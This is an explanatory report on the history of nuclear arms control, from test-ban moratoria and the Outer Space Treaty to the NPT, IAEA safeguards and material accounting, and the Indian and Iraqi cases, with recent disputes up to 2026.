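### The end of the monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, surprising most American intelligence officials and military planners. The United States responded by developing the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

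Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is only one observation, and that a single large shock could have changed the result. It therefore cannot show that international control of a powerful technology is impossible, or how often such attempts would fail. It also did not test whether international ownership would have worked, since governments never created the Authority. The records of the negotiations are better evidence of how such talks can break down, particularly when one side already has the weapon and the other is secretly building it. They also show that a government with a monopoly can seriously consider giving it up, at least for a few months after a catastrophic war.

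The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that governments later adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, would inspect nuclear plants but leave them under national control, an arrangement that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had thought inadequate.

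## From 1958: bans and pauses on nuclear tests and on weapons in space

After the talks on international control failed, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built nuclear arsenals. In the mid-1950s diplomats began to discuss a narrower goal, banning nuclear tests. A test ban lets governments keep their existing weapons but makes new designs risky, because engineers cannot be sure that an untested bomb will work. The public worried more about fallout, the radioactive dust from explosions in the air. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

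### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The three nuclear powers stopped testing in the autumn of 1958, while their diplomats met in Geneva to negotiate a permanent ban. Each government announced its own pause, without a signed agreement. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first.

The talks stalled over verification. In the summer of 1958 Western and Soviet scientists had agreed that about 180 monitoring posts could detect nearly all underground explosions above 5 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). American physicists soon found that small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the scientists had assumed, and that a state could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity (known as decoupling). Inspectors would therefore have to visit the sites of suspicious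 tremors. The United States suggested 20 visits and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and said that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) adds that Soviet leaders had exaggerated their nuclear strength and did not want inspectors to find out.

By then the moratorium was over. The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume testing and exploded a bomb the next day. It carried out at least 31 tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history at 58 megatons, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Kennedy ordered underground tests within days, but the United States did not resume atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962. This was a breakout, a rapid move from permitted activity to a forbidden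 capability. The Soviet Union had prepared its tests while the talks continued, and gained a lead of almost eight months in atmospheric testing. The main penalty was criticism, including what Time called "sharp words" from neutral countries.

The American government, like the Soviet one, was under pressure to test. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011) calls the moratorium fragile from the start, because weapons establishments were pushing hard to resume testing. The National Security Archive (2003), which publishes declassified American documents, describes pressure on Eisenhower and Kennedy to allow tests of small battlefield weapons. In a July 1961 Gallup poll, Americans favoured testing by two to one. By contrast, Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* finds great reluctance to resume testing in Britain, and no strong lobbying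 from the armed forces or atomic scientists there.

The pause lowered the number of tests for a time, from well over 100 worldwide in 1958 to none in 1959. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In 1962 there were about 178 tests, more than in any other year, so part of the moratorium's effect was to postpone tests.

### The partial ban of 1963

Negotiations resumed after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union again failed to agree on inspections. The United States had lowered its demand to seven a year, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. They solved the problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. It allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris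 spreads beyond the borders of the country conducting the test.

Verification was easy for the tests that the treaty still banned. An explosion in the air releases debris that aircraft can collect far outside the country responsible, so neither side had to admit inspectors. Exempting underground tests also made the treaty acceptable to people who wanted new weapons. The American military chiefs supported ratification on condition that the United States kept up an active programme of underground tests.

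The United States and the Soviet Union have not tested in the atmosphere since the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. France and China refused to sign it, and France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. Fallout dropped sharply, but testing overall did not slow down. Governments carried out about 600 tests up to the end of 1963 and about 1,450 afterwards.

| Period | Nuclear tests (approximate) | Limits at the time |
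|---|---|---|
| 1945–1949 | 7 | None |
| 1950s | 290 | Moratorium from late 1958 |
| 1960s | 705 | Moratorium until 1961, partial ban from 1963 |
| 1970s | 550 | Partial ban; from 1974, a US-Soviet agreement to stay below 150 kilotons |
| 1980s | 440 | As in the 1970s |
| 1990s | 57 | National moratoria; comprehensive treaty from 1996, not in force |
| 2000s | 2 | As above |
| 2010s | 4 | As above |
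| 2020–2026 | None confirmed | As above |

The partial ban therefore worked very well as a public health measure but did little to slow weapons development, because the laboratories could learn most of what they wanted from underground tests.

### A treaty that states observe although it is not in force

Nuclear testing fell sharply at the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China stopped in 1996, when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. As with the currency rules that von Stein studied, much of the change in behaviour came before countries signed the treaty. But governments had been negotiating it since 1994, and France and China held their last series of tests knowing that a ban was close.

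The treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. The negotiating states understood "explosion" to mean any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). Laboratories may still do "subcritical" experiments, which use fissile material but stop short of such a reaction.

The treaty takes effect only when all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear reactors or research have ratified it. By February 2026, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified, but the treaty still lacked nine of the 44 ratifications it needs, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that prepares for its entry into force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted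 to match the American position. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. They are the only countries known to have tested nuclear weapons since 1996, and only North Korea has done so this century.

The monitoring network is nevertheless running, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified. Its stations detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO puts the network's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, but the threshold is lower at some sites. Liang cites two experts linked to Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, who found that records of past explosions at a known test site could help the network detect new ones of a few tonnes.

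The network does not include on-site inspections. The treaty provides for these, and for formal requests for an explanation, but only once it is in force.

### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. He gave the order to the Department of War, but the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, as Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. Some people thought he meant missile tests. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

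The Russian defence minister, Andrei Belousov, responded by proposing preparations for a test in the Arctic. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, warns that if one country resumes testing, others could follow one after another. The United States might lose from this, because it has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only 45. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists agree other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. If they are right, the moratorium protects an American lead, so its survival since 1992 is weaker evidence that the United States has given up something it wanted.

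In February 2026 the United States directly accused China for the first time of violating the test ban. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said China had carried out a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020 and had hidden it by decoupling. A colleague later put the tremor's magnitude at 2.75. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

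The seismic evidence is thin:

- The CTBTO's network picked up two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. It says that they were far below its threshold and that it cannot tell from these data what caused them.
- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, estimated 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT if the events were explosions, according to Osugi. It found strong compressional waves, which are typical of explosions, but said that earthquakes can produce a similar pattern when only one good station has recorded them.
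- The published coordinates are more than 100 kilometres from the test site, though with so little data the location is uncertain.
- No one has announced finding radioactive traces, which would be direct evidence.

Decoupling could explain the weak signal. It cut the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 70 in the best case on record, which was in a salt dome. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang cites, estimated a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock like that at Lop Nur. An apparent 3 to 15 tonnes would then correspond to a real explosion of 60 to 600 tonnes, close to the "hundreds of tons" that DiNanno said China was preparing for. The accusation is therefore physically possible, but a small earthquake could have produced the same signal.

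Such a test would have had some military use. The Academies thought explosions below 100 tons could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, and larger ones of up to a kiloton could help improve designs. But a state that cheats below the threshold would learn much less than it could from full-scale tests.

The United States suspected China before it made the accusation. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from a Polish research institute, notes that the head of US military intelligence spoke of preparations at Lop Nur in 2019, and that the State Department said in a 2020 report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to data from seismic stations. The US government may also have evidence that it has not released. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to learn how to detect decoupled tests. The NNSA (2026), the agency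 that maintains American warheads, repeated the accusation against China when it announced the experiment. A week later, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed an American report that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, at China's suggestion.

### Starfish Prime

The 1963 treaty covered outer space because both superpowers had already tested there. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. Its electromagnetic pulse, which works like a power surge, disrupted electricity and radio in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

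The effect on satellites was slower. A nuclear explosion leaves radioactive fragments that give off electrons, and in space the Earth's magnetic field traps many of these electrons in a belt around the planet. Satellites that pass through the belt absorb radiation on every orbit, which wears out their solar panels and electronics. In the months after Starfish Prime, at least six of the few dozen satellites in orbit failed. They included Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1, and the American communications satellite Telstar 1, which had gone up the day after the test.

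Low Earth orbit now holds more than 13,000 satellites. Cole's *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* describes a model published in November 2026 by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Princeton. In it, a one-megaton explosion about 480 kilometres above the South Atlantic disables 98 per cent of the modelled satellites within a week. About 20 collisions follow within two years, because dead satellites cannot steer out of the way. Other experts expect less immediate damage. Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026) reports an estimate that a third of the satellites in low orbit would fail within hours or days, with more to follow. The damage depends heavily on the size and position of the explosion, but on either estimate the attacker would lose satellites too.

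### What the Outer Space Treaty bans

In 1963 the UN General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made this binding. Under Article IV, parties may not place in orbit "any objects carrying nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction", install such weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. The treaty also bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on celestial bodies. A party violates the treaty as soon as it puts a nuclear weapon in orbit, even if it never sets the weapon off (Cotterell, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*).

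Article IV leaves a great deal out:

- Nuclear missiles may fly through space on the way to their targets, because they do not enter orbit.
- States may put conventional weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union mounted a cannon on a military space station in 1974 and reportedly fired it.
- States may attack satellites with conventional weapons fired from the ground, at least as far as this article is concerned.

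In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested the limits of the treaty's wording by deploying a missile that could send a nuclear warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth once. The United States decided that this did not violate the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit and the test flights carried no live warhead. The Soviet Union retired the system in 1983.

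The treaty has no inspectors either. Parties can ask to visit each other's installations on the Moon, but they have no right to examine a satellite before or after launch.

### Tests against satellites

The treaty allows conventional attacks on satellites. The Soviet Union and the United States both practised them during the Cold War, and since 2007 four countries have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile.

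| Country | Date | Target | Altitude | Debris large enough to track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | January 2007 | Fengyun-1C | about 860 km | about 3,500 pieces |
| United States | February 2008 | USA-193 | about 250 km | about 175 pieces |
| India | March 2019 | Microsat-R | about 280 km | about 130 pieces |
| Russia | November 2021 | Cosmos 1408 | about 480 km | more than 1,500 pieces |

Altitude matters as much as the number of fragments. At 250 kilometres, the thin upper atmosphere slows debris, and most of it burns up within weeks or months. At 860 kilometres, debris can stay up for decades, and much of the Chinese debris is still in orbit. After the Russian test, the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their spacecraft.

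In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles against satellites. It gave up little by doing so, because it had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it had more satellites to lose than anyone else. The pledge still allows it to build such missiles, test them against an empty point in space, and use other anti-satellite weapons. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and India abstained, so none of the three other countries that have done such tests supported it. More than 35 states have joined the pledge, but most of them have no such weapon. No country has destroyed a satellite with a missile since the pledge, but these tests were years apart before it too.

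Meanwhile, Russia has developed another way to attack satellites. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists five launches of probable anti-satellite prototypes between 2017 and 2025, the last four into orbits matching those of American national security satellites. According to Ars Technica's *US Space Command* (2026), the head of US Space Command said in April 2026 that Russia was now fielding such weapons for operational use. If they carry no nuclear warhead, neither Article IV nor the 2022 pledge applies to them.

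### Interceptors in orbit

The United States plans to put its own conventional weapons in orbit. Its Golden Dome missile defence programme, which Trump ordered in January 2025, includes satellites that would ram enemy missiles while their engines are still burning. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union banned space-based missile defences, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. No treaty has banned them since, because the remaining ban on weapons in orbit covers only weapons of mass destruction.

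Physics and cost are harder obstacles. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and a satellite in low orbit is near any given launch site for only a small part of each day. The system therefore needs a great many satellites to keep a few within reach. Scoles notes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that the constellation does not yet exist. President Ronald Reagan's plans for a space-based defence in the 1980s faced the same difficulty, and the government cancelled the interceptors in 1993.

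Twelve contractors had passed ground tests, the new programme's first milestone, by August 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Space Force is offering prizes of $126 million to each team that passes the next stage, and another $40 million to the first. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that could do everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, put the cost at $185 billion over ten years, but for a more modest goal. The first stage of his plan, due by 2028, would use existing technology to defend against surprise attacks on national leaders and attacks by smaller nuclear states.

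A former defence official doubts that the programme will outlast Trump's presidency because of its price, the party disputes and the president's close personal association with it (Waterman, 2026, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*). No rule forbids the interceptors, so if they never fly, it will probably be for reasons like these.

### The suspected Russian nuclear weapon

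In February 2022 Russia launched Cosmos 2553, a satellite that it said would test equipment under radiation. The US government came to believe that the satellite was part of a project to put a nuclear anti-satellite weapon in orbit, and made its concern public in 2024. The satellite is not a live weapon, according to the German research institute SWP (2025), though American media have reported that it carries a dummy warhead.

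In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia said it still respected the treaty and that the Council should ban all weapons in space. Its own draft calling for this broader ban failed the next month, with seven votes for and seven against. Russia could use such a ban against American interceptors, and the United States objected that nobody could verify it.

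In November 2026, German media reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch an armed satellite called Sputnik-S. It is thought to be an operational version of Cosmos 2553, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026). Meduza reports that the services warned early that month of a possible launch within 60 days, and that the satellite had been stored near Moscow for several years. The Russian embassy in Berlin dismissed the reports as propaganda. German officials would not confirm them, but a government spokesman said the government took them "very seriously" (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*).

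The US Defense Intelligence Agency also believes that Russia is developing such a satellite (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Cole that the evidence of any nuclear plan was "extremely thin" and that the United States had eventually acknowledged that there was nothing nuclear on Cosmos 2553. The intelligence behind the new warning is secret, and a satellite that stays in storage for years might be waiting for a political decision or might not be a weapon.

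### Why orbit has stayed free of nuclear weapons

As far as anyone knows, no state has ever kept a nuclear weapon in orbit. The treaty may deserve only some of the credit, because a bomb in orbit was a poor way to attack a country. It would pass over its target only a few times a day, while a ground-based missile could reach it in about half an hour. It would also be hard to repair and easy for the enemy to track. In September 1962, more than four years before the treaty, the Kennedy administration said it had no plans to put such weapons in orbit. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), based partly on interviews with negotiators, lists weapons of declining military value among the areas where arms control has succeeded. Bennett also finds it hard to tell whether a treaty creates a norm or records an existing one.

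Article IV allows conventional weapons in orbit, yet for decades states put almost none there. This suggests that cost and limited usefulness were enough to keep most weapons out of orbit, even where no law banned them. The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because the 1972 treaty banned one important kind of conventional orbital weapon for thirty years, and a nuclear weapon can do far more damage per satellite launched.

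The best evidence that the treaty mattered is the Soviet missile of the late 1960s, which stayed just inside the rule by flying only a partial orbit. It shows that Soviet planners saw some value in attacking from orbit, although a partial orbit also suited their aim of approaching the United States from the south to avoid its northern radars. The treaty probably also gave each superpower less reason to develop orbital bombs as insurance, because the other had publicly given them up.

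A weapon against satellites has a different military value, and that value has grown. Western armed forces depend on satellites more than Russia's do. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) finds that the Soviet Union and later Russia invested in anti-satellite weapons to keep their nuclear deterrent credible, and that they included destroying American satellites in their plans for nuclear war. American interceptors in orbit would presumably give Russia another reason to want such weapons. But a nuclear explosion in orbit would damage Russia's own satellites too. Analysts quoted in PBS's *Intelligence agencies suspect Russia is developing anti-satellite weapon to target Starlink service* raise the same objection to another suspected Russian weapon, which would also damage satellites indiscriminately.

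Podvig also argues that even a government that wanted a nuclear explosion in space would have better options than keeping the bomb in orbit, such as launching it on a missile when needed, as the United States did for Starfish Prime. A Russian launch of an armed Sputnik-S would therefore be strong evidence that the treaty cannot restrain a state that sees a use for the weapon. If Russia does not launch one, the existence of better options would explain the decision about as well as the treaty would.

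## From 1968: how the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the main international rule against the spread of nuclear weapons. It lets five states keep them and forbids all other members from acquiring them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that those other members use their civilian nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

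### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would distribute it for uses such as medicine, farming and electricity. That agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), began work in 1957. Its founding statute requires it to promote nuclear energy and to ensure that its help does not "further any military purpose". The shared stock of material stayed small because countries mostly bought reactors and fuel directly from the United States and other suppliers.

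IAEA inspectors made their first visit in 1962. At first they checked only particular items, such as a reactor sold on condition of inspection, so a country could have one reactor under inspection and another that was never inspected. Inspections still work this way in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. The agency now has 181 member states and about 2,500 staff, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*.

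The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave governments a stronger reason to limit the number of nuclear powers. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It was due for renewal after 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

### What the members promised

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The main promises, in the text published as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office), are these:

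- The five may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other states to make them.
- The other members may not make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". They must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use.
- All members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that can are to help others develop it.
- All members must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

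Inspectors check the promise not to acquire weapons, but the promise to pursue disarmament has no deadline, numerical targets or inspections. The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only voluntarily, at sites the IAEA selects from lists they provide. They can also keep their status permanently, because the treaty's 1967 cutoff date is fixed and any one of them can block an amendment.

The treaty does not mention uranium enrichment or the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). A member may therefore do both, provided that it declares the work and has a peaceful purpose. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have banned national plants of either kind. The NPT allows them, although a legal plant becomes a threat if its product goes into weapons. *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004) reports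 that State Department planners warned their superiors around 1968 that members could come within weeks of a nuclear arsenal by stockpiling fuel for supposedly peaceful purposes.

Article X also allows a member to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council and explain what the events are, but no one else has to agree with the explanation. A state could therefore build nuclear plants openly as a member, with foreign help, and then withdraw and use them for weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

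### Safeguards step by step

Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections for civilian nuclear material. They follow the material because it is the chokepoint for nuclear weapons. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them easier to track than most goods. (Some proposals for AI would track specialised computer chips in a similar way.)

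1. **Declaration.** The state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and gives the IAEA the designs of its nuclear plants. Inspectors compare the designs with the buildings, during construction and afterwards.
2. **Accounts.** Each plant keeps a ledger of material that arrives, leaves or changes form. At intervals the operator measures everything on site and compares the total with the ledger.
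3. **Seals and cameras.** Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and install cameras, so that they do not have to measure everything again on each visit. If a seal is intact, the last measurement still holds. When the IAEA hoped to return to Iran in June 2026 after a year of war and broken access, its head said that checking the seals would come first, as Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports.
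4. **Inspection.** Inspectors count items, weigh containers, use radiation detectors and take samples for laboratories. They choose some items at random and may arrive at short notice.
5. **Report to the Board.** The IAEA's staff report suspected violations to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The Board decides whether a state has broken its agreement, as it found Iran had in June 2025.
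6. **Referral to the Security Council.** The Board can refer a violation to the Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force.

The IAEA cannot punish anyone. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, separates the ability to detect a violation from the response, which it leaves to governments. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto that response, which Baruch had wanted to prevent.

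In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 191 states, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But safeguards do not cover all nuclear material. They do not fully apply until uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so inspectors do not keep accounts of ore. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine's reactor, after making an arrangement with the IAEA.

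### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA plans its work around a "significant quantity". Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines this as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The glossary also gives estimates of conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

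| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, as metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium, as a pure compound such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more uranium-235), as metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

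The figures allow for losses during manufacture, but critics consider them too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and later designs can use less. Lower figures would require more inspections and more precise measurements for the same level of assurance.

The timeliness goal is the IAEA's target for how soon it should detect that a significant quantity has gone missing. For highly enriched uranium the goal is one month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* explains that, in principle, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The one-month goal is longer than the conversion time for metal, so a state that diverted uranium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish making bomb parts about three weeks before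 the next one. The conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops in secret and tested the other components, which few states could do. But a state planning to cheat would have a reason to prepare this way.

### An accounting example

Inspectors can easily check the accounts at an ordinary nuclear power station, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that they can count, and none should be missing. Plants that handle material as powder, liquid or gas are much harder to check, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the pipes.

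For such a plant, the accountants calculate the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in used fuel and ships out 7,950 kg. Its closing stock should be 250 kg according to the ledger. If the operator finds only 240 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for, which is more than a significant quantity.

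An apparent gap may still be only measurement error. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing, expressed as a standard deviation. For 8,000 kg of plutonium, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a gap or surplus of 10 kg is well within the normal error.

If measurement errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, they would investigate any gap above about 132 kg (1.645 standard deviations). A theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 to about 6 per cent. For the accounts alone to give a 95 per cent chance of detection, about 263 kg would have to be missing, enough for more than 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

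The example uses a realistic size. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, which would yield roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reports that the plant's completion has been repeatedly postponed. The 1 per cent figure dates from the 1970s and better instruments can reduce it, but even a tenfold improvement would leave a standard deviation of 8 kg.

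More frequent accounting helps detect a sudden theft. If the same plant balanced its accounts every month, each balance would cover about 667 kg, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kg. A thief who took 8 kg at once would then have about a one in three chance of setting off the alarm. A thief who took two-thirds of a kilogram each month would still be almost impossible to detect. This calculation leaves out errors in measuring the plutonium already inside the plant, which would make detection harder.

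*Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* traces this argument to a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Inspectors also use cameras, seals, radiation detectors and checks on the pipework, which can reveal plutonium leaving the building by an unusual route even when the accounts balance. These methods make theft riskier, but they do not give inspectors the numerical assurance that the accounts were meant to provide.

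### India's test and the suppliers

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use this help for peaceful purposes, and described the test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

The phrase sounded less strange then. Engineers had proposed using nuclear explosives to dig canals and release natural gas, and Article V of the NPT promises members without nuclear weapons a share in any benefits from such uses. But the treaty bans those members from having nuclear explosive devices of their own, whatever the declared purpose, because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. India had not joined the NPT, so it did not violate the treaty. It also did not evade the IAEA's inspectors, because they had no right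 to inspect the reactor.

India's test showed that peaceful assistance could provide the material for a bomb. The NPT already barred members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to non-nuclear states unless the material would be under IAEA safeguards. Some members had begun meeting in 1971, as the Zangger Committee, to agree on which goods this rule covered. After the test, the main exporters set up a second group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France, an important exporter that did not join the NPT until 1992.

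The suppliers published their first guidelines through the IAEA in 1978. They agreed to require physical protection and safeguards, control resale, and take special care when exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 1992 they adopted a second set of guidelines for dual-use goods such as precision machine tools, which Iraq had been buying from Western companies. In effect, the suppliers made specialised equipment a second chokepoint, alongside fissile material.

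The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government enforces them through its own export laws. The group can also make political exceptions. In 2008 it exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, even though the group was formed in response to India's nuclear test. The controls are also hard to reconcile with the NPT's promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful technology. Countries without a chemical industry had made a similar complaint about poison gas in 1925.

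### Iraq and the sites it had not declared

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. The programme's methods included separating uranium with large electromagnets, as the Manhattan Project had done at Oak Ridge.

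The earlier inspectors may have done their job properly. Safeguards compared a state's records with the material at the sites it had listed. If the state processed a separate supply of uranium at an unlisted site, its records could still match what inspectors found while it built a bomb. More precise measurements or more frequent visits to the listed sites would not have revealed the other supply.

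Governments had accepted this limit when they designed the system. The treaty's preamble describes monitoring at "certain strategic points", and the treaty requires safeguards to avoid hampering economic development. Countries with large civilian industries did not want inspectors moving freely through their factories. The IAEA could in theory ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed grounds for suspicion and had few sources of information beyond what states told it. Before 1992, a state also did not have to provide the design of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time it could legally have built almost the whole plant.

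Iraq also planned to cheat at its declared sites. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under safeguards and build one bomb before inspectors could stop it. The Gulf War interrupted the work. Iraq meant to use the gap between inspections, so the weakness was the timeliness goal rather than the list of sites.

In 1992 the IAEA's Board shortened the delay by asking governments for designs as soon as they decide to build. In 1993 the agency began a wider reform to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplementary agreement. States that accept it must report on much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared nuclear sites at short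 notice. They can also swab surfaces for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away completely.

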